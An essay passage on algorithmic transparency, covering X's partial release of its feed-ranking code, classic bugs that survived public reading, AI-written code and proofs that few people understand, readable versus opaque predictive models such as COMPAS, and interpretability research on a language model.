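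The release only partly shows how X applies labels. *Excluded to reduce gameability*, from the blog Onyx Digital, describes how Grox looks for coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies, and ordinary code then determines whether the result is used. The code discards the result if the model flagged only one reply, if the newest reply isn't among those flagged, or if the person who started the conversation has already replied to the account. Otherwise it attaches a label that can limit how far the reply spreads. All of this is public, but the prompts that tell the model what to look for are not. *What's missing*, an unsigned inventory of the repository, adds that X replaced several cutoffs for how severe a violation has to be with the placeholder 9.99.

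Readers can't tell from the release how much a checkmark counts. xAI lists an author's verification status among the facts that the new system attaches to each post, but how Phoenix uses those facts depends on its model weights, and X has not published the live version's weights. Coleman told TechCrunch that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves, but they can run only the small version. Onyx Digital quotes X's documentation as saying that production "uses a larger model with more layers and wider embeddings". The small model might estimate the football post's risk of being reported at 1 in 4,000, and the large one at 1 in 2,000.

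Some of the 13 dead ends may no longer matter. For example, it is unclear whether the rewritten system still has an evergreen table or whether X still matches users' interests in the old way.

The August code explains some things that had puzzled users. Someone who refreshes her feed may get almost the same posts because the software can save scored posts for three minutes and reuse them, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. The code may also explain some complaints of "shadow bans", in which a platform quietly hides users' posts. X applies two sets of filtering rules, and a post from a stranger has to pass 26 checks that don't apply if the viewer follows its author. The same post can therefore reach an author's followers and nobody else, but an author can't tell from the code alone whether this happened to her.

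X introduced a settings page called "Under the Hood", where users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows whether X has labeled their account or posts. The file may be more useful to an ordinary user than the published code.

### Why X keeps some of it back

The title of Onyx Digital's post, "excluded to reduce gameability", gives the reason for leaving out the Grox prompts. If spammers knew the model's exact criteria, they could write spam that it doesn't catch. Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules or safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them.

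The risk of gaming is a better reason for hiding cutoffs and prompts than for hiding ranking weights. A spammer who learns that X removes posts with a severity above 0.8 can adjust his posts until they score 0.79. But if he learns that the weight of a reply is 5, he still has to write something that people will reply to. Some will do that by begging for replies. Since publishing the weights, X has added labels for such posts, and according to X, a post with such a label gets no credit for predicted replies. So publishing the weights does make gaming easier, but X can respond without hiding them again.

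Keeping spam rules secret can also hurt honest users more than spammers. A spammer with a thousand accounts can discover a hidden rule by trial and error, while an honest user who breaks it once may never find out what she did wrong. Any spammer can already read in the published half of the spam check that a reply from the person who started the conversation will shield his account. The risk of helping spammers is no reason to hide the prompts from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

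Musk wrote in July that X had to review its code for vulnerabilities before the August release. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, noted that some security researchers shared the concern, because attackers can study published code for flaws that the company hasn't fixed. Supporters of publication replied that outside readers might find long-standing flaws. The security concern supports delaying publication but doesn't support keeping the code secret permanently.

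Platforms also treat their ranking logic as a trade secret. X weakened that argument for ranking weights by publishing its own. The argument is stronger for the live Phoenix model, since a competitor could copy the trained model's weights and run it. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders can't tell from a release whether the company had a good reason for a given omission.

X could hardly publish its users' reading histories, which Phoenix needs to make its estimates, so even a complete release of the code and the model would not let a stranger work out what appeared in someone's feed. A user could work out what appeared in her own feed if X gave her the history it had fed into the model.

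### Whether the published code is what runs

Everything so far assumes that X uses the code it publishes. Musk seems to have understood that people might doubt this. On 15 July 2026 he promised to make "the entire codebase of X open source, with no exceptions", and Hutchinson reports that he would also invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app was running the public code. Ten days later Musk repeated the promise and gave August as the date. IT之家 observed that X had not yet named any auditors or explained how they would work.

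X kept only part of this promise. The release it announced on 13 August covered only "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline", as quoted in Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*. Even within that scope, the ad auction, the database of who follows whom and the live retrieval server are missing, according to *What's missing*. No report of an outside check seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

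Slashdot readers questioned at once whether the published code was the code X runs. One wrote that releasing code builds trust only if people can verify that it is the code in use, and users have no access to X's servers. Another compared X to Google, which publishes the code of the Chromium browser and adds its own changes to make Chrome. A third expected the general code to be genuine, but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. As Bekavac and Mayer point out, Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2017 that outsiders can't confirm that disclosed code is what runs.

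Outsiders can still detect some differences between the published code and the running system. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, when several posts from the same conversation make it through the ranking, the August code keeps only the highest-scoring one. If users regularly saw two branches of one conversation in a single feed, X would probably be running different code. But a feed that followed this rule would be weak evidence that X runs the published code. Some Slashdot readers suspected X of boosting Musk's own posts, and a private version of the code could do that while following every other published rule.

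X has kept the repository up to date since August. In a thread from December 2026, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, listed the changes so far and their dates (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The weight for marking a post "not interested" was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each step was exactly 10%, which suggests that someone was adjusting the weight by hand. By December it had reached −55.72, and the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. If the reply weight was still 5, the football post from the earlier example would now score slightly above zero, even if Phoenix's predictions about the viewer stayed the same.

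Mick also could not tell from the public code whether X penalises posts that beg for replies. The December code looks up the new labels for these posts, and nearly everything needed to penalise them is switched on. But one last switch, inside the ranking, is not in the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on too, because X would be unlikely to look up the labels of 200 posts every time it builds a feed and then ignore them. That is a sensible guess, but an engineer at X could check whether it is right.

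## Whether published code is in fact read and understood

Few of X's users read its code as Mick does, and he has an AI model to help him. X's ranking code is long and parts of it are missing, so it is a hard test of Sandvig and colleagues' claim that published algorithms are comprehensible. A much easier test is a method of about ten lines that nearly every programmer learns as a student.

### An error in the textbook

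Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating this with the half that remains. Searching a list of a billion entries takes about 30 looks. The program keeps two numbers, low and high, that mark the ends of the part it still has to search. It finds the middle by adding them and dividing by two.

Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that nearly all binary searches get this sum wrong. The programming language Java normally stores a whole number in 32 bits, which allows a maximum of 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps round to the negative end of the range and comes out 4,294,967,296 too low.

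Suppose the search has narrowed to the entries between positions 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000. The sum of those positions should be 3,500,000,000, but it wraps to −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C, the results are unpredictable.

One repair is to subtract before adding. The gap between the two positions is 500,000,000, and half of that is 250,000,000. Adding this half to the lower position gives the right answer, 1,750,000,000, and no intermediate number exceeds the limit.

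Bloch had written the faulty line himself, in the binary search for Java's standard library. It stayed there for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. The same mistake went unnoticed for two decades in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, although Bentley had proved his program correct and then tested it. Bentley knew that binary search was hard to get right. He wrote that the first version appeared in 1946 and the first one that worked for lists of every length in 1962. In his first lecture to the new doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, who included Bloch, he had them write a binary search, and most of their versions were broken.

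So a great many programmers had read the line, and they knew what it was for. Bentley's book explains that it sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down. That is true of numbers in general and false of numbers in 32 bits. People have since argued about whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the way computers store integers, as *a survey of binary search* notes. In Knuth's terms the algorithm was fine and the programs were wrong. A reader can therefore understand a published algorithm perfectly and still be mistaken about the programs that implement it. (In fairness to the readers, the error only matters for lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable when Bentley wrote.)

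Bloch's fix for C also needed fixing. Within four days, a programmer objected in a blog post, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006), that Bloch had missed the root of the problem. His line added the two positions and then converted the sum to a type of number that can't be negative. In 2008 Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows, so the conversion may come too late. Bloch's page now converts each position before the addition. The new line also has one closing bracket too many, and the survey reproduces it with the extra bracket. Any C compiler would reject the line, so the error is harmless, but somebody evidently copied the line without running it.

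A quiz on binary search from Communications of the ACM shows why readers find such errors hard to exclude. Readers see one incorrect version after another and must then argue that the sixth is correct. They can refute a version by finding one list on which it fails, but to show that the sixth is correct they need an argument that covers every list.

### Code that many use and few examine

Bloch also wrote Java's version of TimSort, a sorting method that Tim Peters devised for the language Python in 2002. TimSort finds runs, which are stretches of a list that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps a queue of runs waiting to be merged, and is meant to keep each run longer than the next two combined. If that rule holds, the lengths grow so fast that a short queue is enough for any list. Java's version reserved room for at most 40 runs.

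Suppose runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 entries are waiting when the program finds a new run of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 plus 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20 into a run of 45, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then confirms that 80 is more than 45 plus 30 and continues. But 120 is less than 80 plus 45, and the program doesn't check that sum. If this happens often enough, the list of waiting runs outgrows the space reserved for it and the program crashes.

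Stijn de Gouw and colleagues discovered the flaw in 2015, when they tried and failed to prove with a computer's help that Java's version was correct. They then built a list of about 67 million entries that crashed it. Java's maintainers enlarged the queue instead of adding the missing check. In 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that the larger queue was still too small.

In both of these cases people read the code and missed the problem, but hardly anyone read the code that contained the Heartbleed bug. The bug was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's websites use. In 2012 OpenSSL gained a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back to show that the connection still works. The sender includes the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a single byte, give its length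 as 65,535 bytes, and get back the byte along with nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

The missing check was a single comparison between the stated length and the real one. A colleague reviewed the new code before its release but overlooked the omission. Anyone could then read the code for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm independently found the bug in 2014. OpenSSL had only one full-time programmer at the time.

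More readers might have caught Heartbleed, but they would not have helped with the binary search error, since thousands of people had already read that code. A crash, an attempted proof and specialist security work, rather than casual reading by the public, exposed these three errors, so these cases offer little support for the idea that openness by itself brings scrutiny.

Openness did help once someone had noticed a problem. Bloch could show that the error in Java was also in a textbook, a stranger could dispute his repair within days, and an engineer at another company could correct it. The owners of HP's webcam, by contrast, could only wait for an update.

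### Open to whom?

Wikipedia is probably the best place to see what happens when algorithmic systems are not secret. Automated tools review the huge number of edits made to its articles every day. Almost all their code is public, including the learned models that sort good edits from bad ones, and so is most of the data. Developers also discuss the designs in public forums, where they have to explain their intentions and answer critics. Geiger draws on years of ethnographic research there in *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia* and finds the openness itself "overwhelming to navigate".

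Geiger asks who such systems are open to. Suppose a newcomer writes an article about a local band, and it is deleted the same afternoon with the note "CSD A7". A veteran knows that this is the rule for quickly deleting articles that give no sign of why their subject matters. She also knows which tools queue articles for deletion, and she can join the debate about changing those tools. The newcomer could in principle join too, by opening a ticket on the site where developers track requests, but she would first have to learn that the site exists.

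Being able to program would not help her much because, as Geiger writes, newcomers also have to learn how code works within Wikipedia's culture. If someone asks how to use a tag that a bot responds to, a link to the bot's source code is a bad answer. Geiger concludes only that benefiting from openness takes time, skill and confidence, which people have in very unequal amounts, and not that openness is useless. His evidence comes from one unusual community and doesn't measure how many people are shut out. Still, Boston's published school rule had favoured well-informed parents in the same way.

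Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the public's difficulty has a more basic cause than a lack of training. In *Physicality and Comprehensibility* (2017), he compares two devices that keep an engine at a steady speed. In the old, mechanical one, two balls hang from a spinning shaft and swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes the throttle. Bellovin saw a picture of one as a child and understood it immediately.

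The software equivalent has to read a speed sensor, ignore its false signals, and average the last several readings. It also needs a range of speeds in which it does nothing, such as 980 to 1,020 turns a minute for a target of 1,000. Otherwise it would keep opening and closing the fuel valve to correct tiny deviations. None of these steps is difficult, but there is nothing to watch or touch, and Bellovin writes that most people can't sense what is happening.

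He chose an unusually clear machine for the comparison, whereas few people could explain a mechanical watch by looking inside it. Some software rules also become clear with a good example, as Boston's did with three imaginary students. But source code rarely includes an example, so someone has to make one up.

Bellovin, who enjoyed reading code when he was a working programmer, mentions a famous comment in the 1975 version of the Unix operating system: "You are not expected to understand this". Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, later explained that he and his colleague had meant it in the spirit of "this won't be on the exam", but that the real problem was that they hadn't understood what was going on either.

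### What programmers misread

Experiments suggest that trained readers misread even tiny pieces of code. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, Gopstein and colleagues (2017) showed 73 programmers short snippets in C and asked what each would print. Some snippets contained one pattern suspected of causing confusion, and others did the same thing more plainly. Of the 19 patterns, 15 caused significantly more wrong answers than their plainer versions.

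One of the patterns is a number that begins with a zero. In C, 013 means eleven, not thirteen, because the leading zero marks the number as base eight, making it one eight plus three. A programmer who doesn't know this has no reason to look it up, since she thinks she has understood the line. In a later study of 14 well-known open-source projects, Gopstein and colleagues found one of these patterns about once in every 23 lines.

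A snippet in an experiment is far easier to understand than real code because it is only a few lines long, although the reader has no comments, no colleague to ask and no chance to run it. At that rate, an auditor who reads 615,000 lines would meet about 27,000 such patterns. Most wouldn't matter to her question, but she couldn't know in advance which ones did.

### Code that its programmers did not write

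Until recently, a person had to type or copy each line of a program, which took at least a moment's thought. AI tools have changed that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues normally review before they are accepted.

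By April 2026 the average developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

Reviewers coped mostly by reading a smaller share of the code. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. If about 90% of changes came from AI and 32% had no human reviewer, then at least a fifth of all changes came from AI and had no human reviewer. The developer who asked for such a change may have read it carefully or not at all.

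The quality of the code didn't visibly suffer. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. This is evidence against the fear that unread code breaks things, at least within the months of the study. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, so Bloch's binary search would have counted as a success for the nine years before its bug was found. The company's code also grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, which left more code where such an error could go unnoticed.

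The gains were large in repositories created since 2022 and very small in older ones. He and his colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology it uses. Weizenbaum would have expected old code whose history has been lost to be hard for newcomers to understand, and perhaps it is hard for AI tools too.

Several recent studies have asked developers how well they understand code, or tested them on it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers worked on an unfamiliar existing program with and without Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they performed better on the tasks, but they understood the program no better on any type of question the researchers asked. Ten of the 15 participants said Copilot had not helped them understand the code. One said they could write code "without having to think or understand" the parts it interacted with.

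In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), about half the participants said they understood the AI's code as well as their own, and the average rating for the AI's code was only slightly lower. But when researchers interviewed 33 people afterwards, all of them said that in general they understand generated code less well than code they write. Nine said it feels more like a stranger's code. The difference in ratings may have been small because the tasks were small, or because people judge their own understanding poorly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) goes further than either study and concludes that coding agents harm understanding.

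Someone outside a company who couldn't understand a line of its code could once ask the programmer who wrote it. If a model wrote the line, the programmer may have to ask the model, so the outside reader loses that fallback.

### Algorithms that a model found

AI also devises textbook-style algorithms. One classic problem is to connect a set of places as cheaply as possible. Suppose a cable between towns A and B costs 1, B to C costs 2, A to C costs 3, and C to D costs 4. A standard method adds cables from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. It adds the first two, skips the third because A and C are already connected, and adds the fourth, for a total cost of 7. Computer scientists call the result a minimum spanning tree.

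For decades, researchers looked for a way to find a network's minimum spanning tree without random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the network's size. Khanna, Putterman and Song presented one in November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that a model had "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

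That last job makes an algorithm understandable, and it was optional. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that addressed 372 open problems. One of them contained a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Fortnow (2026) lists it in *Open No More* among the results that came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems. She found the paper that solved it so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help".

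Anyone could download these papers, so they were fully published. In 2016, Sandvig and colleagues could reasonably assume that a published algorithm had an author who understood it.

Theorists have begun trying to manage this problem. For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, has new rules that limit each author to five submissions and require a video for each paper in which an author explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules are needed because AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

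A recorded talk is weak evidence of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. Reviewers also have little time to watch the talks, and they don't have to. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, and at 25 minutes each the videos would last nearly 700 hours. But the organisers have at least identified the right test, which is whether a person can explain the result and answer questions about it.

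### Checked and understood

Code is checked when someone has established, by testing or proof, that it has some stated property. It is understood when a person can explain why it has that property and what would happen if part of it changed. Bentley's readers understood binary search, but their checks had missed a case. It is now common for code to be checked without being understood. In November 2026 Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson relates in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line every five seconds would need about twelve years of working days to finish.

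DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think that a check of this kind misses the point of a proof. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued against attempts to prove programs correct by formal logic. They held that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read, criticise, generalise and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's manuscripts "industrial pollution" because the manuscripts use up the limited attention that process depends on.

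They have a point about attention, and the reviewers at He's company would probably recognise it. But binary search counts against their trust in the social process. Bentley's proof was widely read, taught and reused, and the error still survived for twenty years. In TimSort, an attempt at a formal proof exposed an error that readers had missed. A formal proof of Bentley's program would also have caught the overflow, provided that whoever set it up had described numbers as the machine stores them. If they had described ordinary arithmetic instead, the computer would have accepted the faulty line.

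A reader who trusts a checked program still has to know exactly what the check covered. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Aaronson has no patience with people who doubt the Lean proofs, which he considers more certain than journals normally require, but he too wants people to understand them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects mathematicians who grasp the new ideas to do many new things with them.

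Whether a person needs to understand an algorithm or only needs someone to have checked it depends on what she wants to do. A passenger needs someone to have checked the flight software, and gains little from understanding it. Boston's School Committee needed to understand its two candidate algorithms, because both had been verified by proof and the members had to choose between them. A critic who thinks a rule is unjust also needs to understand it, because knowing that it passed its tests gives her no grounds for objecting.

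AI may help a reader of the code, since models can read code as well as write it, as they did for Bekavac and Mayer. This works well when the model's answer points to something specific. If the answer is that a certain line multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, a person can open the file and check. An answer that nothing in 615,000 lines uses a certain label is much harder to confirm, because the person would have to search everything the model searched, including places where the label has another name. Many accusations against a platform depend on answers of this second kind.

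## Whether systems that learn from data are a different case

A patient reader can work through binary search or X's spam filters one instruction at a time. A learned model consists of numbers set by a training procedure, and nobody chose them for a reason. Some people think this makes learned models impossible to understand, unlike ordinary programs.

### One filter, written and learned

In 2008 Kathrin Passig wrote a filter to stop her Twitter bot from following spammers. The filter, which she describes in Eurozine, consisted of yes-or-no questions about an account. Did more than 17 of its last 20 tweets contain a link? Were none of them replies? Did its description contain words like "free", "bargain" or "credit"? Each yes added a point and each no took one away, and the bot treated any account with three or more points as a spammer.

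If those had been the only questions, a newspaper that tweets only links and never replies would have scored 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the bot would have followed it. Passig chose the questions, the points and the cutoff herself, and could have given her reason for each.

A learned filter can use the same three questions but have a training procedure set the points. One of the oldest procedures, the perceptron, takes only a few lines of code. Each question starts at zero points, and an account counts as spam if the points for its yes answers add up to more than zero. The program then goes through accounts that people have labelled. When it misses a spammer, it adds a point to each question answered yes for that account, and when it wrongly flags an honest account, it subtracts a point from each question answered yes for that one.

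Suppose the examples are a spammer with three yeses and the newspaper. The spammer's total is zero, so the program misses it and raises the value of all three questions to one point. The newspaper now scores 2 and is wrongly flagged, so the program lowers the values of the questions about links and replies back to zero. It now gets both accounts right and stops. The finished filter looks only for the sales words. It would flag a woman who works for a credit union and chats with her friends all day, though Passig's filter would have given her −1.

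The filter treats links as irrelevant because of the one newspaper in its examples, not because anyone decided they were. But it has only three numbers, and anyone can see what is wrong with it, so learning alone hasn't made it hard to understand.

This changes as the system gets larger. Suppose a filter counts 10,000 different words in a message and combines the counts into 500 intermediate sums, each with its own weight for every word. It ignores negative sums, then weights the rest to reach a verdict. This is a small neural network, and it has 5,000,500 weights. The effect of the word "free" now depends on every other word in the message. The training procedure would still fit on a page, but nobody could learn from it what the filter does with "free". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this to evolution, which has simple basic principles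 but produces extremely intricate organisms.

### A mismatch that access doesn't cure

Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that a third source of opacity would remain without the first two, secrecy and lack of skill. Even an engineer with full access to a model and years of technical training can find it opaque, because the training procedure selects whatever combination of thousands of features produces the fewest errors, while people reason about a few things at a time and expect each to mean something.

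Burrell's examples included a spam filter that gave each word a weight. A person reading a stranger's offer to share a fortune recognises a familiar kind of story. The filter adds up the weights of separate words, many of them innocent, which bears little resemblance to how the person recognises the message. Burrell also examined a small neural network that read handwritten digits. The network did not divide the task into steps that a person might use, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

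In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar adds some mathematical reasons why learned models are hard to understand. A learned model may weigh billions of relations among its variables, and it often lacks the smoothness of formulas that people find easy. In a simple credit formula, for example, more debt always means a lower score, but in a learned model the score might fall until the debt reaches $5,000, rise until $6,000 and then fall again. Someone who knew the scores at $4,000 and $7,000 could not guess the scores in between. Lazar writes that even the most advanced researchers often adjust a model's settings until it does well on a test, without knowing why it works.

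This argument is convincing for the filter with five million weights, but it doesn't apply to the filter with three weights. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often people need the larger kind.

### Three rules instead of 130 questions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people need models they can't read much less often than they suppose. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. When each piece of data has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of arrests, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) says more cautiously that having a readable model without losing accuracy may be possible for some applications.

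Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the proprietary re-arrest score that ProPublica examined and that US courts use. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took the records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, and learned this model from them:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a re-arrest within two years.
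2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Their program, CORELS, adds a list's share of wrong predictions to a penalty for each rule, and looks for the list with the lowest total. They set the penalty at 0.005, so an extra rule has to correct at least one prediction in 200 to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that each unfinished list could reach. If that is higher than the total of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and every longer list that begins the same way. When no lists are left to try, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total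 on the training data. On the Florida records this took less than a minute.

CORELS produces a model that fits on an index card, but its training procedure depends on a set of theorems that few people could follow. A neural network has a short training procedure that produces an enormous model.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-arrest. The results varied by about two percentage points from one part to another, so the lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate. Several other learning methods, some much more complicated, did no better. None of these results is impressive, since predicting "no re-arrest"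 for everybody would have been right about 55% of the time.

Because people can read the list, they can also see its faults. It predicts re-arrest for a man with no prior offences if he is 20, but not once he turns 21. It rates a woman with three prior offences as low risk at 20, high risk at 21 and low risk again at 24, which a judge would find hard to defend to her. When Angelino and colleagues ran the search again without using sex as a factor, they found an even shorter list that has comparable accuracy and removes most of these oddities. It predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

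The three-rule list, which uses only age, sex and past offences, also had much the same racial disparity in its errors as ProPublica found in COMPAS. Black people in the data tended to be younger than white people and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this could also explain the disparity in COMPAS, although COMPAS might produce it in some other way. They claim only that people can argue about their list's fairness more easily, not that the list is fair. They also warn that such lists can't be used to make policy, because the lists only predict, and ignore how much worse one kind of mistake may be than another.

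Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it is not a learned model, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. People can't read it because the company keeps it secret. Secrecy is the first obstacle on Burrell's list and has nothing to do with learning. In the most famous comparison of this kind, then, the machine-learned model is the one people can read.

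A long questionnaire is also more likely to contain errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will have at least one error, and a defendant who can't see the calculation has little chance of spotting it.

### When a simple model is enough

Rudin (2025) offers an explanation for such ties in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He also believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin argues that his first point undermines his second, because if a great many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple.

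She expects this when the outcome is noisy. Two men of the same age with the same record may leave jail on the same day, and police may re-arrest only one of them. No model given only their ages and records can predict both outcomes correctly. A complicated model can fit such chance differences in its training data, but they don't recur among new people, so fitting them doesn't improve its predictions.

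A photograph of a chair, on the other hand, always contains a chair, so there is no noise of this kind, and a larger model can keep improving by picking up finer detail. Rudin accepts that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate work on images and language, but says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

That is a large concession, since it covers HP's webcam, chatbots and any program that reads posts or medical scans, though Rudin thinks researchers can still build some readability into vision models. A social media feed falls in between. Whether a user will like a post is a noisy question, but the post consists of words and pictures, and the platform has an enormous record of past likes. Rudin's argument doesn't show that a short list of rules could replace X's ranking model, and outsiders don't have the data to try it.

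Even for tables of meaningful facts, the evidence is mixed on whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than readable models. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found neither a direct trade-off nor any sign that readable models were inherently easier to explain. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects a wider gap in accuracy where the data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the question contentious, and reports that some attribute this to the lack of an objective measure of readability.

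*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) questions whether "readable" models give good reasons for their predictions. For example, a 40-year-old man with five prior offences doesn't match the first two rules in the Florida list but does match the third. The list's full explanation is that he isn't a man of 18 to 20, isn't aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and has more than three prior offences. Only the last condition matters, because everyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction. This is obvious with three rules, but a decision tree with hundreds of branches can include dozens of irrelevant conditions in an explanation, and a reader may need a second program to find the one that matters.

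The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and train a simpler one to imitate and explain it. Rudin objects that if the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives a wrong account of one case in ten. Even a good imitation may reach its answers in a different way. An accurate imitation of COMPAS could use race even if COMPAS doesn't, because race is correlated with age and criminal record. Another popular method highlights the parts of a picture that a neural network relied on. Rudin shows a picture of a dog in which this method highlighted nearly the same parts to explain the label "Siberian husky" as to explain "transverse flute".

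Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for serious decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Under that rule, courts would have known before paying for COMPAS that a readable model was equally accurate in Florida. Rudin admits that readable models take more expert time to build, and that a company can hardly charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy.

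### Tracing an answer inside a language model

Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model, so researchers have tried to read the models themselves. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The model passes text through a series of layers, each containing many artificial neurons that output numbers. Studying single neurons reveals little, because each one typically takes part in several unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, which they called a replacement model, to reproduce the neurons' work using 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at any time. They worked out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. If these were all about Texas, they labelled the feature "Texas".

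They could then trace, for a single prompt, which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They dropped the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. The replacement never matches the original exactly, so each graph also contains "error nodes" that represent the difference and that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on, because the method copies those choices from the original model.

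One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model output Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To test whether the model had only memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California. The model then output Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because the experiment changed the original model and not just the imitation. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so the two-step explanation is incomplete.

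They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples they published are the successes. They warn that an audit using the method would have a "very significant likelihood" of missing a computation that matters for safety. Researchers who want to know what kinds of mechanism exist can choose prompts on which the method works, but a court that wants the reason for one particular decision doesn't have that choice.

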